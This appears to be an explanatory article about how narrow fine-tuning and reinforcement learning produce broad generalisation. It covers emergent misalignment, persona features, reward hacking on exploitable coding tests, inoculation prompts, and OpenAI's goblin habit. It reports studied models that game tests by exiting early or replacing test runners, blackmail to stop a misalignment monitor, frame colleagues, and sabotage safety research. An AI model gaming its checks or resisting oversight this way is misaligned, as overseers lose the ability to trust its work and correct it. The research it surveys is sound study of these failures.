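Fine-tuning could leave the model as a modern assistant, a 19th-century speaker, or an assistant that is modern except when someone asks about birds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a typical training answer has a probability of 0.002 under the first behaviour and 0.2 under each of the others. Every example then favours the 19th-century speaker over the modern assistant by 100 to 1, and 208 examples make the modern assistant extremely unlikely. But no number of bird names can distinguish the 19th-century speaker from the assistant that is old-fashioned only about birds, because both predict the data equally well. This is the same underspecification as in the two-feature example. The choice between these two behaviours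 depends entirely on the last term, P(behaviour), which represents how inclined the model was towards each behaviour before fine-tuning.

Betley and colleagues suggest that this term favours the general behaviour because GPT-4.1's earlier training data contained many 19th-century speakers and presumably nobody who spoke like one only when naming birds. This explanation is post hoc, and they have no general theory that would let a developer predict which datasets will have such an effect. They also repeated some of the experiments on open models, so the behaviour is not unique to GPT-4.1.

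### Whether training settings can separate the two

Zhang and colleagues looked for training settings that would teach a model the narrow task without making it broadly misaligned. They trained models from the Qwen and Phi families on insecure code and on several kinds of bad advice. In most cases, misalignment outside the narrow task rose as the loss on the training data fell.

They then trained one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on risky financial advice under various learning-rate schedules. In some the rate fell smoothly, and in others it restarted or repeatedly rose and fell. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. With only 24 test questions, the largest alignment advantage in such a pair was 16 or 17 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, it shrank to between 1.5 and about 4 points, so most of the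 apparent gain had been noise.

This is to be expected from the two-feature example, because a schedule changes how quickly the weights move but contains no information about which generalisation the developer dislikes. The search covered only one model and one dataset, so it doesn't rule out a helpful schedule for other models or datasets. Zhang and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that models reach a broadly misaligned solution much more easily than a narrowly misaligned one, as measured by efficiency and stability.

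Narrow fine-tuning makes answers to some questions more harmful than others, and these differences are partly predictable. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal state on each test question before the fine-tuning, reduced the record to 150 numbers, and fitted a linear model to predict how harmless the answers would be afterwards. On held-out questions, the linear model explained roughly 20% to 50% of the variance in harmlessness scores. A developer can't use this method to judge whether a new dataset is safe, because it only predicts which questions will go wrong after a given fine-tuning run. Some of its accuracy may also reflect that certain questions leave more room for a harmful answer.

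Language models wrote most of the datasets in this research, and they may pass on their own traits through the data. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from human answers to chemistry questions on StackOverflow, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and the other with the most downvoted. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more.

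Wang and colleagues had found almost the opposite when they trained GPT-4o on human-written data, including insecure functions from real software and wrong solutions to maths problems. Misalignment appeared only as the models became incoherent, and it was below 1% for every dataset once the researchers excluded those models. The two groups used different models, data and scoring, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Either way, any explanation that relies on bad content has trouble accounting for the upvoted chemistry answers, because users had judged them the best available.

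### Lost safety training

Training on new data can overwrite what a model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A language model first learns from a huge collection of text and later learns to be a safe and helpful assistant. If narrow fine-tuning weakens the effects of that later training, the model might return to behaviour it learned from the text. This would explain why training on even good chemistry answers does some harm.

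The evidence that this is the main cause is weak. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and so had no refusal training to lose. Before fine-tuning, it already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few narrow areas. After training on bad advice, it became broadly misaligned, much like the ordinary GPT-4o. Betley, Tan and colleagues also found misalignment in a model that had never been trained as an assistant. They tested it by asking it to fill in a code template, a format that one referee thought was too close to the training data.

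Scores on individual questions are also evidence that fine-tuning on insecure code does not simply return a model to its state before assistant training. Zhang and colleagues scored a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for harmlessness before assistant training, after it, and after further fine-tuning on insecure code. On a message from a bored user, the scores were 97, 100 and 83, so the insecure-code model did worse than the model before assistant training. On a complaint about a husband, the scores were 68, 99 and 94, so the insecure-code model stayed close to the assistant. Across larger sets of questions, the scores before assistant training and after narrow fine-tuning had an average correlation of about 0.3.

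OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o on bad advice also made some features of its internal state less active, including several related to answering questions and giving advice. Artificially restoring the feature whose activity had fallen most brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Pushing the original GPT-4o away from such features often did little to make it misaligned, so losing them seems to remove a protection but does not seem enough to cause misalignment by itself. The restored feature is most active at the marker that opens every assistant reply. This hints at another explanation for the broad change, that the effects of narrow training spread through tokens that all conversations share.

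### Overlap between training and test prompts

The effects of fine-tuning may also spread to test questions because the model processes them much like the training prompts, as the first-order formula suggests. Zhang and colleagues found a link between such overlap in processing and similar shifts in internal states. The link was strong when they used the last token of each prompt at a middle layer, where overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in one measure of similarity. Overlap accounted for 26% at the final layer, and averaging over all the tokens of a prompt also gave low figures. Random directions explained almost nothing in any version of the analysis.

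Nadaf came closer than they did to calculating the dot product in the formula. For questions unrelated to the training data, he subtracted the log-probability of an aligned answer from that of a misaligned one, and calculated how the first fine-tuning step would change this difference. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, a step on insecure code favoured the misaligned answers more than a step on the same code with an educational request. But the gap was only about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared, and the gradient from ordinary, harmless chat pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than the one from insecure code. Most of the first step's effect on these answers therefore has little to do with whether the training data are bad.

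Overlap may explain how far a change travels, but it leaves open why the change takes a malicious form.

### A shared persona

In this research, a persona is a consistent character that a model's replies can express. Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many personas from its original training text, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to provide insecure code, so strengthening the villain persona lowers the loss on the insecure-code data. Strengthening it also changes replies on other subjects, because the persona is not specific to code.

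To test the idea, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, each with its own activation direction. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and picked the 1,000 that changed most in the relevant way. They then added or subtracted these one at a time. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona", is normally most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The increase in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison.

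The researchers changed the feature directly, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation. The result also holds beyond GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open models. Adding single features to well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers with the same content did. It may therefore matter that the training data shows the assistant itself giving the bad answers.

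The persona account also explains the bird-name result, except that the persona is a 19th-century speaker instead of a villain. It explains the result with upvoted chemistry answers less well, since no obvious character links that training data to harm.

If one shared persona carries the misalignment, blocking it during training might leave the narrow lesson in place. Nadaf tried this with the 14-billion-weight Qwen model. He gave the original model the same replies under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and used the differences in its internal state to find a small set of directions for recklessness. Removing these throughout fine-tuning on narrow bad advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn. Nadaf cautions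 that he measured broad misalignment and retention of the narrow lesson with the same alignment scores, so some of the loss in retention was automatic. Reckless advice may also be too much a part of the persona for any method to remove the persona and keep the advice. A fairer test would need a desired trait that the persona does not include.

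## Exploitable coding tests: what reinforcement learning teaches besides the exploit

Researchers chose the bad answers in the insecure-code experiments, but in reinforcement learning a model can find bad answers by itself if a flawed reward function rewards them. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests. The model can earn the reward by solving the problem, or by writing a program that quits before the tests run, which a poorly designed grader counts as a pass. Quitting early is an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developer did not intend.

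Hacking a coding test is a problem in itself because the resulting program doesn't work. The larger worry is that a model that learns to hack may become misaligned on other subjects too. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the first report of this happening in a laboratory's own training. According to later papers, their models learned to hack coding tasks and then also cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research.

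### Training on wrong tests

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built an open version of this experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that a correct program fails, but two exploits still work. The program can exit with a success code before any test runs, or it can recognise the test inputs and return the outputs needed to pass. The prompt described both exploits as weaknesses of some training environments, so the model did not need to discover them.

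The training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of policy gradient. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight pass and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantage is +1.73 for each pass and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

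Jose and Stastny measured misalignment in three ways:

- In Petri, an automated audit, one language model plays out conversations designed to tempt the trained model into bad behaviour, and another scores the transcripts. They used 101 scenarios and eight scores, such as how far the model deceives users unprompted.
- In Monitor Disruption, the model learns that a company is about to install a system that could detect misalignment by reading its internal state. It also gets information that it could use for blackmail to stop this.
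- In Frame Colleague, the model assists at a trading firm that will expand its AI programme if one more human manager breaks the rules. The model has an opportunity to invent such a violation.

A model's overall score is the average of ten numbers, eight from Petri and one from each of the other two tests. Jose and Stastny kept only the Petri scores that were relevant to misalignment and differed between models. This selection may make the differences between models look somewhat larger than they would with the full set of Petri scores.

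The researchers ran the training five times in each condition. Models that learned to hack did so almost every time by the end of training, and their misalignment rose as the hacking began. Misalignment did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. It was also lower in models trained on a patched version of the environment, where the exploits no longer worked.

Inoculation prompts, which tell the model during training that hacking is wanted, also prevented the rise. One said that the model's only goal was to get the grading script to pass. Another asked it to hack whenever it could, because this would help researchers test their environments. The models hacked as much as before, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack. As in the educational version of the insecure-code data, the same kind of output had a different effect when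 the request gave an innocent reason for it.

The size of the original effect depends heavily on Monitor Disruption. Without it, ordinary Llama scored 0.265 before training and 0.298 after learning to hack, a rise of only 0.033. Critics have called blackmail scenarios of this kind unrealistic, so the smaller figure deserves some weight. The experiment also can't test whether desired generalisation is retained while undesired generalisation is suppressed, because an honest program could not pass the incorrect tests, so training offered no honest coding skill to learn. It can measure only the suppression.

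### Documents that present hacking as acceptable

An inoculation prompt has to be present throughout training. A developer might prefer to protect a model beforehand, especially if somebody else will train it later. Jose and Stastny tried this with about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) that describe reward hacking as helping developers find and repair weak tests. One is a fictional magazine article dated 2035 about how AI researchers learned to welcome exploits. They trained Llama on an equal mixture of these documents and ordinary pretraining text, then gave it the same reinforcement learning as before.

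Judging by its answers, the model had accepted the message before reinforcement learning started. It spoke much more favourably of reward hacking than ordinary Llama did, and it was more approving when shown examples of the hacks it would later learn. It also applied the idea to related tasks. It often kept its view even when a prompt warned that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, or when another model argued against the view for several turns.

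Reinforcement learning nevertheless made this model more misaligned than ordinary Llama. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, all 126 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of four and five would be equally likely, so the chance that the document group would have the four highest scores is 1 in 126 (*p* = 0.008). This is the lowest *p*-value possible with so few runs.

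One possible explanation is that the documents had already made the model misaligned. They raised its rate on Monitor Disruption from about 0 to 0.9 before any reinforcement learning, and Jose and Stastny are not sure why. But the main result holds without that test. On the remaining nine scores, the document-trained model began at 0.298, not far above ordinary Llama, and rose to 0.432 after learning to hack. In the patched environment it rose only to 0.334, so most of the increase came with the hacking.

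The document-trained model also learned to hack sooner, but Jose and Stastny argue that this added little training in hacking, because GRPO updates stop once every answer in a group succeeds. Consistent with this, misalignment stayed flat after hacking reached its maximum. They suspect instead that the documents strengthened a link between reward hacking and misalignment that the model already had.

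Inoculation prompts still worked on the document-trained model, although the one about getting the script to pass was unreliable. So an approving sentence in the prompt was more effective than training on 200 million tokens of approving documents.

### Adding an association and overriding one

Jose and Stastny explain the failure by suggesting that overriding an association is much harder than adding a new one. Llama presumably learned from its original training text, which was vastly larger than their collection of documents, that reward hacking goes with other bad behaviour. The documents would have had to break that link.

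To test this, they wrote another 19,000 documents, in which AI systems that hack also tend to judge actions by their consequences. When Llama was trained on these documents first, learning to hack made it give consequentialist reasons much more often in answers to ethical questions. Learning to hack had no meaningful effect on this in ordinary Llama, and training on the documents alone did not produce the same increase. The documents had therefore changed what the model learned from the later training, which the inoculating documents had failed to do.

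The control shows that documents of this kind can steer later generalisation, but it does not isolate the reason for the difference, because success meant that a new trait appeared in one case and that an old one remained absent in the other. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that the inoculating documents also added an association between hacking and helpfulness. A model could hold this association alongside its earlier one, and training it to hack might then strengthen the traits linked to either. Jose and Stastny tested only one model and one environment, and a larger or more specific collection of documents might work better.

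The finding casts doubt on checking such an intervention by questioning the model before reinforcement learning. A developer who did this with the document-trained model would have concluded that the inoculation had worked.

### Replications with different results

Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, published an open replication of the Anthropic work in March 2026. Their models consistently learned to hack, but broad misalignment was mostly low and varied between models and tests. They found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts, and the highest rates of misalignment on the Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague tests came from runs that used these prompts.

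Several differences could explain why these results conflict with Jose and Stastny's. For the inoculation test, Golechha and colleagues used Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, a tenth as many as Llama. They trained it once under each of six prompts, whereas Jose and Stastny did five runs per condition. Golechha and colleagues also used a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its original behaviour, and later runs led them to expect more misalignment without it. Their judge counted only clear cases of misalignment, such as evil intent or deliberate harm, and their programming problems could be solved honestly.

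The low rate of misalignment is probably the most important difference. A similar run of the same model with the same penalty averaged 4.3% over six tests, mostly because of an 18% rate on Frame Colleague. If ordinary training raises misalignment by only a few points, chance differences between single runs can make a useful method look useless or harmful. When a reader of the post raised the low rates and wide error bars, the response was that they did make it hard to say much about inoculation.

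Golechha and colleagues also trained models on about 70,000 documents describing the exploits, written without stressing or denying a link to misalignment. This raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. The early harm that Jose and Stastny saw may therefore come from training on many documents about hacking, regardless of how those documents present it.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, provides a stronger counterexample. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks. Neither model had been trained on descriptions of the exploits beforehand. Both found them, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before using them. In some tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

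The habit spread to new coding tasks and to a chess environment where cheating was possible, but hardly any further. Both models scored about zero on six tests from the Anthropic study, apart from Monitor Disruption, which Kimi had sometimes failed even before training. In unfamiliar environments they often tried one exploit and gave up. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a collection of exploits and no general drive to get reward, let alone a malicious character.

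The researchers also reversed the inoculation prompt, telling GPT-OSS during training that hacking was a sign of a broken, misaligned model. If the meaning of an act in its context determines how it generalises, hacking despite this warning should have made the model more misaligned. The model hacked less for a while and then resumed, and the warning had no effect on the misalignment tests. However, the researchers added the warning only after the model had learned to hack, and the model never mentioned the warning in its written reasoning, so it may have ignored it.

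Both models can become broadly misaligned, as they do after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about reward hacking may lead a model to treat many separate tricks as one trait, perhaps one that belongs to a villain. The variety of their tasks may also have mattered, since a single identity as a hacker is less useful to a model that has many tricks to learn. They have not tested either explanation, and the models may simply have had too little training. Reward hacking can therefore lead to broad misalignment, but does not reliably do so.

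### How hacking starts and spreads

None of these experiments shows how often a model would start to hack without encouragement. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code* with a number game. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test. The reward depends only on whether the test passes, so the model can also earn it by rewriting the test or changing the target. The researchers check the arithmetic separately, so they know exactly which passing answers solve the original problem.

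Eight small open models were trained with reinforcement learning in this environment. The exploit was available to all of them, but only two learned to hack, while the other six got better at the game.

The researchers then added supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept those that passed the test, as developers commonly do. Solutions in which o4-mini had cheated also passed, and these made up 1.2% of the final data, or fewer than 200 examples. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked, but during reinforcement learning the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90%. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all.

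The examples seem to have determined how the models hacked as well as how often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, almost always overrode the test. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned by reinforcement alone always changed the target instead. In one case the target was 57, but the model could only make 175, so it entered 175 as the target.

Khalifa and colleagues then tested the models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The share of solutions passing the visible tests that did so by cheating rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for a Qwen model specialised in code. The models now cheated mainly by writing the expected answers into their programs rather than by overriding the test, so more than one exploit had spread. But the prompts used the same two-file format and the same reminder that only passing the test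 would earn a reward. The researchers did not test for misalignment outside programming.

### Correcting the reward

Fixing the grader is the most direct remedy. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 1 − *p*, with *p* set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Honest solutions still earned 1 and failures 0. The table shows the effect on advantages, before division by the standard deviation, in an invented group of eight answers with two honest solutions, four hacks and two failures.

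| Penalty *p* | Group average | Honest solution | Hack | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | +0.375 | +0.125 | −0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.125 | −0.375 |

Without a penalty, training reinforces hacks and honest solutions equally. A penalty of 0.25 favours honest solutions, but hacks still score above average, so training continues to reinforce them. Only the largest penalty makes hacks less likely from the start. The smaller penalties begin to work when failures become rare, because a hack is then the lowest-scoring answer in the group. If the group contains no honest solution, however, a hack scores higher than a failure under all three penalties. The method therefore needs a model that can sometimes solve the problem.

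The experiment used the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Every penalty brought hacking below 20%, and larger penalties did so faster. The model also kept getting better at the game. On HumanEval, the cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased, but stayed well above the original model's 3%.

Removing o4-mini's cheating solutions before fine-tuning worked better still. Hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the share of honest wins reached about 78%, the highest of any method. Filtering requires one reliable check of a fixed dataset, rather than a detector that runs throughout training, as a penalty does. In the number game, detection is easy because every hack changes a part of the files that should stay the same.

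Prompts were worse at preserving honest performance. A strict instruction not to tamper with the test stopped the hacking, but honest wins fell to zero. With an inoculation prompt, the model hacked almost every time during training, but almost never after the researchers removed the prompt. Honest performance fell early in training and recovered only partly, probably because a model that hacks every problem gets little practice at solving problems honestly. Inoculation prevented misalignment in Jose and Stastny's experiment, but that experiment involved no honest skill that the model could lose.

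### What a reward can and cannot separate

A reward can separate two behaviours only if they produce outputs that get different scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026), a survey, describes a grader as a form of compression that gives many different behaviours the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may both get full marks. A better grader could score them differently because their text differs, just as the file check separates honest wins from hacks.

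A grader that sees only outputs can't distinguish between two reasons for writing the same program. A model might write a program that exits before the tests run because it thinks this usefully exposes a weak grader, or because it doesn't care what the user wants. In both cases, the program, the reward and the advantage in the policy-gradient formula are the same. Patching the environment avoids this problem by no longer rewarding the program, whatever the model's reason for writing it. An inoculation prompt keeps the reward but changes the request, which makes the harmless reason a better explanation for the program.

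A simple model shows what happens to reasons that the reward cannot tell apart. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a language model as a mixture of fixed policies, meaning complete ways of responding. Policy *i* has a share *w*ᵢ, which is proportional to e^(*s*ᵢ), and an average reward *r*ᵢ. Training adjusts the numbers *s*ᵢ in the direction that raises the mixture's average reward *R*, which gives

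rate of change of *s*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *R*)

Policies with less than the highest reward eventually disappear. If policies *i* and *j* both earn the highest reward, *r*\*, then

rate of change of log(*w*ᵢ/*w*ⱼ) = (*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ)(*r*\* − *R*)

This is positive whenever *w*ᵢ is the larger share, so the more common policy extends its lead even though both earn the same reward. Suppose a model solves the problem because the user asked in 50% of cases, solves it because it expects a score in 30%, and fails in 20%. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. By the time failures fall to 1%, the first policy's share has grown to 78% and the score-seeking policy's has shrunk to 21%. If the starting shares were swapped, the score-seeking policy would grow to 78% instead. As in the two-feature example, the result depends on the model before training. Real training also changes the policies themselves,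 which this calculation leaves out.

Policies that earn equal reward can behave in obviously different ways when the input changes. Barzdukas and colleagues built an extreme case, which also appears in *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper. They fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions marked "Distribution: A" and refuses those marked "Distribution: B", and Bob does the opposite. The same questions appear under both tags. After fine-tuning, the model responded as each character about half the time.

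Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions with tag A, but not for using either name. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but on the same questions with tag B it fell from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always responded as Alice. The model could still have answered the tag B questions, but the training had selected a character that refuses them. Training on tag B had the opposite effect. The same pattern appeared in larger models, and when the characters reasoned in different languages instead of having different names.

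Mixing both tags into the training would have removed Alice's advantage over Bob. More varied training tasks can separate policies, but only if the policies differ on the added tasks. In another version, the tags were years, and each of three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions made the 2025 policy dominant, and further training on 2026 questions then made the 2026 policy dominant. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. This followed from the researchers' design, because none of the three policies answered 2027 questions and so there was no better behaviour to reinforce.

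## Goblins in ChatGPT: a reward for one personality that reached the others

In the coding experiments, researchers built the flawed graders themselves and knew what the graders would reward. OpenAI found a flawed reward in its own training only months after ChatGPT started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases users had reported, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins". The habit did little harm. OpenAI traced it to a reward that it had applied only under one optional personality, but goblins also appeared for users who had not chosen that personality.

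### How OpenAI traced the habit

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were rare to begin with, and OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

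With GPT-5.4 the creatures became even more common, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which gave the model a particular system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). The "Nerdy" prompt asked for a playful mentor with a passion for science and philosophy. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other answers.

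This ratio doesn't show that training was responsible. A prompt that asks for playful language will produce some odd metaphors in any model, and people who choose a personality called Nerdy may ask more often about fantasy games. OpenAI suspected training because the mentions seemed to increase from one model to the next. Its researchers used Codex, OpenAI's AI coding tool, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

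That percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were. At least 21 datasets are needed to produce it, with the reward favouring creatures in 16 of them. A fair coin tossed 21 times gives 16 or more heads only about 1.3% of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but not as unlikely as this figure suggests, because OpenAI singled out the reward after seeing the results and the same reward scored all the datasets.

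The comparison also used answers to the same task but did not control for other differences between them. Perhaps the reward favoured the playful style OpenAI wanted, and playful answers happened to mention goblins more often. Training would reinforce the goblins either way, because a high score makes the whole answer more likely.

Outsiders can confirm that the habit existed, but only OpenAI has the training outputs and reward scores needed to confirm its cause. The causal explanation therefore relies on the company's own audit.

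### Transfer inside the network

The Nerdy reward explained why ChatGPT mentioned goblins more often under the Nerdy prompt, but not why it also mentioned them without the prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked the mentions during training in samples with and without the prompt. It had applied the reward only to samples with the prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both sets of samples.

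Suppose, with invented figures, that training raises the share of answers that mention a goblin from 1% to 4% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. The first share rises by 3 percentage points and the second by only 0.03, but both quadruple. The first-order formula for language models gives changes in log-probability, which are equal in the two cases, so by this measure the prompt did not confine the effect of the reward at all.

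Equal relative growth also leaves the ratio between the two conditions unchanged. If the reward raised both rates by the same proportion in the released models, most of the 78-fold gap came from the prompt itself or from earlier training. This is an inference, because OpenAI measured the gap in users' conversations but the growth in training samples.

OpenAI published no results from a training run without the suspected reward, so nobody can say how much of the increase would have happened anyway. Something else in the same training could have made the model mention creatures more often under every prompt, which would also produce a parallel rise. The reward is still the best explanation available, because the audit found that it favoured the creature words. The coding experiments provide controlled evidence that reinforcement learning spreads a habit to new tasks, but they did not test personalities.

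Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) supply part of the missing comparison in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on answers that all mentioned goblins. Each run used one system prompt for every example, and they then counted mentions of goblins under that prompt and under others. Because this was supervised fine-tuning, it can show how a habit trained under one prompt spreads to others, but not the effect of a reward.

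One of their prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. After training under it, the share of answers mentioning goblins was 61.9 percentage points higher with that prompt than the average with other prompts, so the habit stayed largely confined to it. The habit spread much more after training under "You are a helpful assistant", when Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers with the training prompt and 39.4% with others.

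Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that a model has a default persona that influences its replies under every prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to this default, they suggest, also changes the default, so the habit spreads to other prompts. They measured closeness by averaging the model's internal state over 10,000 web texts, with and without a given system prompt, and comparing the two averages. Across 15 prompts and four trained behaviours, habits learned under prompts further from the default tended to spread less. The average correlation between distance from the default and confinement of the habit was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

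They also replaced parts of a trained model's internal state with those of the untrained model, to find which tokens the goblin habit depended on. After training under the helpful-assistant prompt, it depended mainly on the tokens that open the assistant's reply, which are the same in every conversation. In models where the habit had stayed confined, it depended mainly on the system prompt's tokens. Dependence on tokens that every conversation shares is one way a habit can spread beyond the condition in which a model learned it.

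These results seem to make the Nerdy prompt an unlikely source of a leak, but they conflict with OpenAI's finding partly because the two are measured differently. Zhao and colleagues subtract one rate from the other, while OpenAI compared relative growth. In a version averaged over three training prompts, goblins appeared in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under others. That ratio of about 160 is larger than the one in ChatGPT. If the original model almost never mentioned goblins, even 0.4% could be a large relative increase. A leak of that size is easy to overlook in a small test, but it produces many mentions of goblins in a product with as many users as ChatGPT.

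Earlier training matters too. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model without a system prompt to mention goblins, then trained it on goblins again under one of the three prompts.

| Goblin training | Goblin rate under the specific prompt | Average under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under a specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under a specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

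In the last row, training under a specific prompt raised the rate under other prompts by almost 22 points, although the same training barely affected the rate there when it came first. OpenAI thinks its models' habit may have started before GPT-5.1. If the ordinary ChatGPT already had a slight tendency to mention goblins when the Nerdy reward began, the reward's effect may have spread more easily.

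Closeness to the default persona explains the goblins less well than it explains other habits, such as sycophancy. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to answer web texts under the nerdy prompt as it would with no prompt, which removed about 94% of the measured distance from the default persona. This reduced the gap after goblin training only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, whereas it reduced the gap for sycophancy from 26.0 to 5.6.

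### Reuse of model outputs

Goblins could also spread through the training data. Developers often use some of a model's answers from reinforcement learning as examples for later supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, and the model starts to mention goblins more often. Some of these answers then become fine-tuning data, and training on them makes the model more likely to mention goblins again.

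No reward is necessary at that last step, because the model learns to imitate the stored answers. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the prompts with these answers, so they may have been stored without the Nerdy prompt. If a developer stored a representative sample of ChatGPT's answers without their system prompts, goblins would be about 2.9 times as common in the sample as in non-Nerdy answers, because of the 2.5% that were Nerdy. A model trained to imitate the sample would learn to mention goblins to everyone.

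An invented example shows how reusing a model's answers as training data can preserve a trait after the developer removes the reward for it. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers. The developer fine-tunes the next model on a mixture of half old answers and half new text with no goblins, and the model reproduces the rate in its data. The rate falls to 0.5%, then to 0.25% in the model after that, so the habit fades over several generations. Now suppose that whoever selects the old answers prefers lively ones, and that an answer with a goblin is twice as likely to be selected. Goblins then appear in about 2% of the reused answers and about 1% of the whole mixture, so the habit hardly fades.

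The habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins continued in GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with that model. GPT-5.5 mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data found many examples with both words, and further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

It is less clear whether the habit had also outlived the reward. OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and it does not specify in its account whether the Nerdy reward was still part of that training. Imitation alone would at most preserve the rate of goblins in the data, so an increase suggests that something else contributed. The reward may still have been active, or the reused answers may have contained more goblins than GPT-5.4's ordinary answers did. Training the same model with and without the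 creature examples would help settle this, but OpenAI reported no such comparison.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of "goblin" then dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. Mentions would have dropped even if the model had unlearned nothing. The figures above imply that total mentions would fall by about two-thirds if Nerdy users started to receive ordinary answers.

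The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes addressed the causes OpenAI had identified, but came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the changes, so its account doesn't show whether they worked.

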